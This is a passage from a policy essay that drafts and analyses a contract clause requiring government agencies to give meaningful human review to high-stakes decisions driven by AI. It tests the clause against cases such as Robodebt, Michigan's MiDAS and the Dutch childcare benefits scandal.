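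Australia's terms are similar. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, the supplier must build in human oversight and a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system at once. Guidance to the agency's own staff on when to disregard an output is optional. The template also makes terms accepted by clicking "I agree" unenforceable, so a supplier's published usage policy would probably have no effect in Australia unless the agency agreed to it in writing, much as under GSA's clause. A template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public agencies, also places obligations mainly on the supplier. Slides from the City of San José list human oversight and auditing among its requirements for contractors.

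The eight-part clause below puts the main duties on the agency instead. It is a new draft that no government has signed and no court has interpreted. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

### What the clause covers

> **1.** A decision includes any score, flag, ranking, summary or recommendation from the System that anyone uses to decide what happens to a person. It also includes a delay or failure to act that has the same effect on a person as a refusal. A decision is adverse if it takes something from a person, refuses them something or imposes a burden on them.

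Without the first sentence, an agency could argue that only the final letter was a decision, much as SCHUFA argued that the banks that bought its scores made the decisions. The second sentence is based on the Dutch childcare case, in which payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application. Claimants lose nothing if a flag only sends their file to an official, but they are harmed if their payments stop while the file awaits review.

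> **2.** An adverse decision is high-stakes if it concerns income support or its recovery, medical or home care, detention, a visa or immigration status, employment or access to a workplace, or the use of force. Any other adverse decision is high-stakes if it seriously affects someone's legal rights, income, liberty, health or safety, even if the System never assessed that person.

The list prevents arguments about whether a particular claimant had savings. The general test covers what the list leaves out, such as the cancelled humanities grants. The last few words protect people who live in a building the system recommends striking.

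> **3.** The Agency must not make or carry out an adverse high-stakes decision that the System's output largely determines, whoever approves it. An output largely determines a decision if a different output would probably have led to a different result. This clause does not cover a calculation that a statute sets out in full, applied to facts that a person has verified.

This part applies to the official with the button because it depends on how the score affected the decision, not on whether anyone signed. The US government already uses a similar test for its own hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) told agencies how to judge whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, which triggers extra safeguards under the White House memorandum M-25-21. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees civil service hiring.

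Under the memo, the test is "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve outputs without studying the record themselves, the output is a principal basis for the decision "notwithstanding the nominal review step". For uses such as résumé screening, the agency must presume that the safeguards apply unless documented facts show otherwise.

The definition is good, but the memo attaches weak consequences to it. The agency decides for itself whether the definition applies, and if it does, the agency can ask its own chief AI officer to waive some of the safeguards. The memo also gives applicants no right to enforce it. A contract could copy the definition and attach a prohibition to it.

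Part 3 is deliberately broad and covers even a refusal that resulted from a contradiction the model found in the medical file. Part 4 allows that refusal if the official has checked the file and relies on it.

### When a review counts

> **4.** Part 3 does not apply if a reviewer decides the case before the decision takes effect. The reviewer must know the subject, be free to reach any result the law allows, make every judgment the law leaves open, and have the full file and enough time to study what matters in it. If the output is a score or recommendation, the reviewer must record a provisional view before seeing it. Whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output, their reasons must rest on other evidence. A person's silence is not evidence against them. In an emergency the Agency may act before review, except by using force, but its decision lapses after 48 hours unless a reviewer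 confirms it.

Most of these conditions are based on systems that did not meet them. The Arkansas nurses knew what care people needed but could not change the hours. Uber's software blocked drivers before anyone looked at their cases. Australian officials considered a job seeker's excuse, but nobody considered whether to cancel the payment. In Michigan and under Robodebt, a person who never saw a letter could end up with a debt.

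Part 4 requires reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it, unlike the Home Office's reported rule for its immigration tool. Kupor adds a useful test, under which reasons do not count if the reviewer merely restates the AI's rationale without checking it against the application. DOGE's reasons for cancelling humanities grants would fail this test.

"The full file" means that the reviewer can open every document, not that they must read all 400 pages. The provisional view works less well if officials receive only cases the model has flagged, because they can guess the output. The agency should therefore mix in some unflagged cases.

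> **5.** The Agency must prove that a review met part 4. The parties presume that a review was nominal if the Agency has no record of the reviewer's reasons or of the documents the reviewer opened. They also presume that a unit's reviews in a given month were nominal if its reviewers missed more than six of 60 seeded test cases that month. The Agency can rebut the presumption only with evidence from the case files. The auditor may check a sample of files if average review time falls below the agreed minimum or reviewers follow more than 90% of adverse outputs.

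The burden falls on the agency because, like Uber in Amsterdam, it is the only party that can show what its reviewers did.

The limit of six misses in 60 balances the risk of failing careful officials against the risk of passing poor ones. Officials who normally miss 5% of the system's errors would fail about 3% of the time, and those who normally miss 20% would pass about as often. But a careful unit that takes the test every month has roughly a 30% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.97¹²). A failed test should therefore require the agency to produce its files rather than end the contract.

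Speed and agreement lead only to a sample check, since some cases are simple and some systems are accurate.

### Banned uses and changing laws

> **6.** Regardless of any review, the Agency must not use the System to rate anyone's general trustworthiness, loyalty or character, or to predict that a particular person will do wrong, unless verified facts already justify suspecting that person. It must not score or select people using data that the schedule does not list.

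The unless-clause applies only to predictions. Nothing justifies a loyalty rating.

In these uses, a reviewer has little to check the output against. The schedule of permitted data is included because the Dutch model used nationality. It protects people only if the supplier reads it before signing and objects to entries like nationality.

> **7.** Parts 1 to 6 apply whether or not any law or policy requires human approval. A repeal, waiver or new policy does not reduce them. If a law treats a program's decision as an official's, it still counts as the program's decision under this contract.

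OpenAI's published clause lacks this independence. Deleting the words "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" would extend its ban to the contractors' employees, though a decision might still escape the ban if an officer merely clicked to approve it.

Policies can change during the term of an ordinary contract. The White House budget office's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), replaced rules that the same office had issued a year earlier. It requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but a later memo could drop that requirement just as quickly.

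The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) explains that Australia's model clauses require the supplier to follow new laws and policies as they appear. This works well when the rules get stricter, but if a new policy abolishes a human check, a contract that only follows current policy loses the check too.

### Records, suspension and subcontractors

> **8.** The Agency must list every use of the System that affects people. For each high-stakes decision, it must keep the output, the reviewer's reasons and a log of the documents the reviewer opened. It must admit an auditor whom both parties chose. If the auditor finds a breach, the Agency must decide the affected cases again, and the Supplier may suspend the function concerned if the Agency does not correct the breach within 30 days. The Supplier may suspend the function at once if no person took part in the decision.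 Neither party may let a contractor or another office use the System or its outputs for decisions about people unless that contractor or office accepts these terms.

A government can easily leave such terms out, even after a disaster, as Michigan did. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither the original contract for MiDAS nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for independent performance audits or for transparency about the algorithm.

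The agency has to list every use, including those it considers harmless, because it may underestimate the stakes of some of them. FedScoop reports that the US health department's latest inventory lists nearly 450 AI uses, of which the department rates only two as high-impact. The department may be right about most of them, but outsiders cannot tell from the inventory.

The supplier should be able to switch off one function without stopping the whole system. Australia's template requires the supplier to stop the whole system as soon as it learns of an "AI incident" or "AI hazard", which in a benefits agency could delay payments to people who qualify. The template also forbids the supplier to insert code that would disable the agency's systems, so a supplier using the template should state that suspension under part 8 is an exception.

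Subcontractors matter because the company that made the model often has no contract with the agency. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets the underlying AI from its developer under a standard online agreement. The developer can prohibit automated decisions in that agreement, but the prohibition does not bind the Department unless the firm puts it in its own contract with the Department.

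GSA's June draft addressed a similar problem with separate terms for four roles, which Crowell & Moring lists as developing the model, hosting it, adapting it and delivering the finished product. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, objected that the terms were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that an agency is using its model. Part 8 therefore binds whoever provides or uses the system under the contract, and places no obligations on a developer that only published the model.

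### Testing the clause on the documented cases

The table assumes that each agency had used a supplier's system under this clause.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Breach, even if an official approves each debt | Only the averaged income supports the debt |
| Michigan, software alone | Breach | No reviewer |
| Michigan, with an investigator | Breach if the finding rests on averaged wages or silence | No other evidence of fraud |
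| Dutch childcare benefits | Breach | Payments stopped before review, and the model used nationality |
| Arkansas home care | Breach | The nurse could not change the hours |
| Score passed to another office | Breach if that office simply follows it | The score is itself a decision |
| Ranked target list | Breach at 20 seconds a target | No time to study other evidence |
| Letter written after the decision | Allowed | It did not affect the result |
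| Granting a claim | Allowed | Not adverse |

In a case like Robodebt, the clause would stop software from averaging a person's income, but not an official from doing the same calculation by hand. The real scheme did not need an AI supplier, so the clause would not have applied to it.

The Dutch result is only partly satisfactory. If the tax authority had kept paying parents during the review and removed nationality from the model, an official could still have reclaimed years of payments over a missing signature. The review would have met part 4, because the official would have correctly applied a harsh law.

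The result in the Arkansas case depends on the word "statute" in part 3. The state later adopted its algorithm through an emergency rule. If part 3 instead exempted calculations set by any "law or rule", Arkansas could argue that the nurses verified the facts and the algorithm merely applied the rule.

One government office could produce a SCHUFA-type score for another. Suppose a tax office scores small businesses for reliability and sends the scores to a licensing office, which refuses nearly every business with a low score. Part 8 forbids the tax office from sharing the scores until the licensing office accepts the same terms. If the licensing office then refuses businesses without reading their applications, the supplier can suspend the scoring.

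The ranked target list is the hardest of these cases to supervise. An analyst meets part 4 if they check the original images and intercepted messages for each target and have the power to remove it from the list. Reading only the model's summaries is not enough, because those are also model outputs. The clause fits slow, deliberate targeting, but a ship's crew with ten seconds to respond to an approaching aircraft could not follow it. The contract would therefore need a separate term for immediate self-defence.

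The two schemes that began with an approval button are easier cases. The base-pass scheme breaches part 6 however long the security officer spends on each name, because it rates trustworthiness. The 300 daily terminations breach part 4. The supplier could show this by pointing out that the agency had no log of opened files, and would not have to prove what the official was thinking.

The clause still allows a model to do ordinary office work, such as translating letters and arranging appointments. But if the model drafts a refusal letter before the official has decided, the draft is in effect a recommendation, and the official needs their own reasons to send it.

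Granting a claim needs no review at all, but taking the money back later does.

There is a gap for AI that drafts the criteria for decisions. A model that writes an agency's eligibility rule could affect thousands of people without producing an output about any one of them. Kupor handles this better, at least for hiring. An agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials adopt AI-drafted qualification requirements or interview questions without a documented check against the actual job. A benefits contract could require a similar check before any AI-drafted rule takes effect.

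### A useful tool that the clause would ban

Part 6 of the clause would probably ban the child protection score that reduced hospital admissions for injuries in a US randomised trial, which would be the wrong result. Part 6 would apply because predicting that a child will enter foster care largely means predicting that the parents will neglect or mistreat the child, and someone's phone call to the agency is not a verified fact.

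Part 1, which lets the system act alone in people's favour, also works badly here because no result is safe for everybody. A high score that leads to an investigation is adverse because the investigation burdens the parents. A low score may persuade the team not to act and leave a child in danger, which can also be adverse.

The parties could fix this by adding an exception to part 6 for a system that reduced serious harm in a randomised trial where people with the same information and powers made the decisions. The teams would still have to meet part 4. Seeded test cases would have to be closed files or exercises.

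The exception's drawback is that some parents would face an investigation partly because of a prediction they cannot disprove. But it would be narrow, because very few systems have passed such a trial, and the benefits agency's model is not one of them.

### Cost, delay and control

Review is expensive, but the cost per mistake depends on how often the system is wrong. If an official's time costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. If one benefit termination in twenty is wrong, the agency spends $400 on review for every mistake the system makes. If officials catch half the mistakes, preventing one costs $800, which is less than one month of a $1,000 benefit.

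If only one termination in 1,000 is wrong, preventing a mistake costs $40,000. An agency that could prove such a low error rate would have a reasonable argument for lighter review, perhaps a quick check of identity and dates, with a full review for anyone who objects before payments stop. It should first have to prove the rate by having a second team decide a random sample of cases.

Delay is a problem for new applicants. The model approves most of them for immediate payment and sends the rest to officials, who may take weeks. Part 1 treats a long delay like a refusal, so an agency with too few reviewers could breach the contract by falling behind. It could make provisional payments to applicants awaiting review, but some would then owe money they had already spent. Hiring more reviewers avoids these debts, and the agency should work out how many it needs before the system goes live. PSC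 asked GSA for a phased timetable for its clause, and an agency could reasonably ask a supplier for one too, starting with one office.

A more principled objection is that a private company should not decide how a public office reviews its cases. A supplier could also abuse the clause, for instance by threatening suspension during an argument about price. Part 8 therefore has an auditor decide whether there was a breach, except where no human took part at all. The agency also gets 30 days to correct a fault. GSA's June draft would have given contractors a similar protection, with written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for bias.

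The objection is strongest when a legislature has deliberately chosen automation. If a new statute orders the agency to refuse flood claims by machine, part 7 still forbids the agency from using this supplier's system to do so. The agency should then be free to leave the contract without penalty and use something else, so that the supplier can decline to take part in the scheme but cannot stop it.

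Many customers will refuse to sign. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. It also recommends short, clear contracts, and this clause is not short. There is political risk too. The Decoder reported that the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company rejected "all lawful use".

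But the Department of War has accepted more specific wording before. On 2 March 2026, days after the original agreement, OpenAI announced additional language specifying that the ban on domestic surveillance covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. The words "deliberate" and, elsewhere in the addition, "intentionally" leave room for argument. The published addition does not specify what the prohibition on high-stakes automated decisions covers.

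Kupor's memo also makes it harder for a civilian agency to call the influence test unworkable, since the government recommends such a test for hiring. Neither example shows that an agency would accept seeded test cases or an outside auditor. Most agencies would probably strike out Part 5 first.

### A shorter version

A supplier that cannot get all eight parts could ask for this:

> The Agency must not act on the System's output to deprive anyone of income, care, liberty, legal status, work or life, or to refuse them any of these, unless an official who is free to decide otherwise has first examined other evidence and recorded reasons based on it. Without that record, the decision counts as automated and breaches this contract. This clause applies whether or not any law requires human approval. An auditor chosen by both parties may inspect the records.

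This version still prohibits the 300 terminations and the Arkansas algorithm, and it also stops the security officer who has only a list of ratings. It fits in one paragraph, and an agency that already reviews its cases properly would have little to change.

It omits several protections. Without seeded test cases, an official could open every file, copy out one fact and follow the score each time. Without the outright bans, the Department could rate its contractors' employees for trustworthiness, as long as an officer also cited something else, such as a debt. The wording might not cover a long delay, or a ranking that eliminates thousands of applicants for a training scheme. The supplier would also have no right to suspend one function, so its main remedy for a breach would be to end the contract.

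If the agency wants to shorten even this version, the supplier should keep the sentence about missing records. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether the records exist, but without them the supplier would have to prove what an official did not read.
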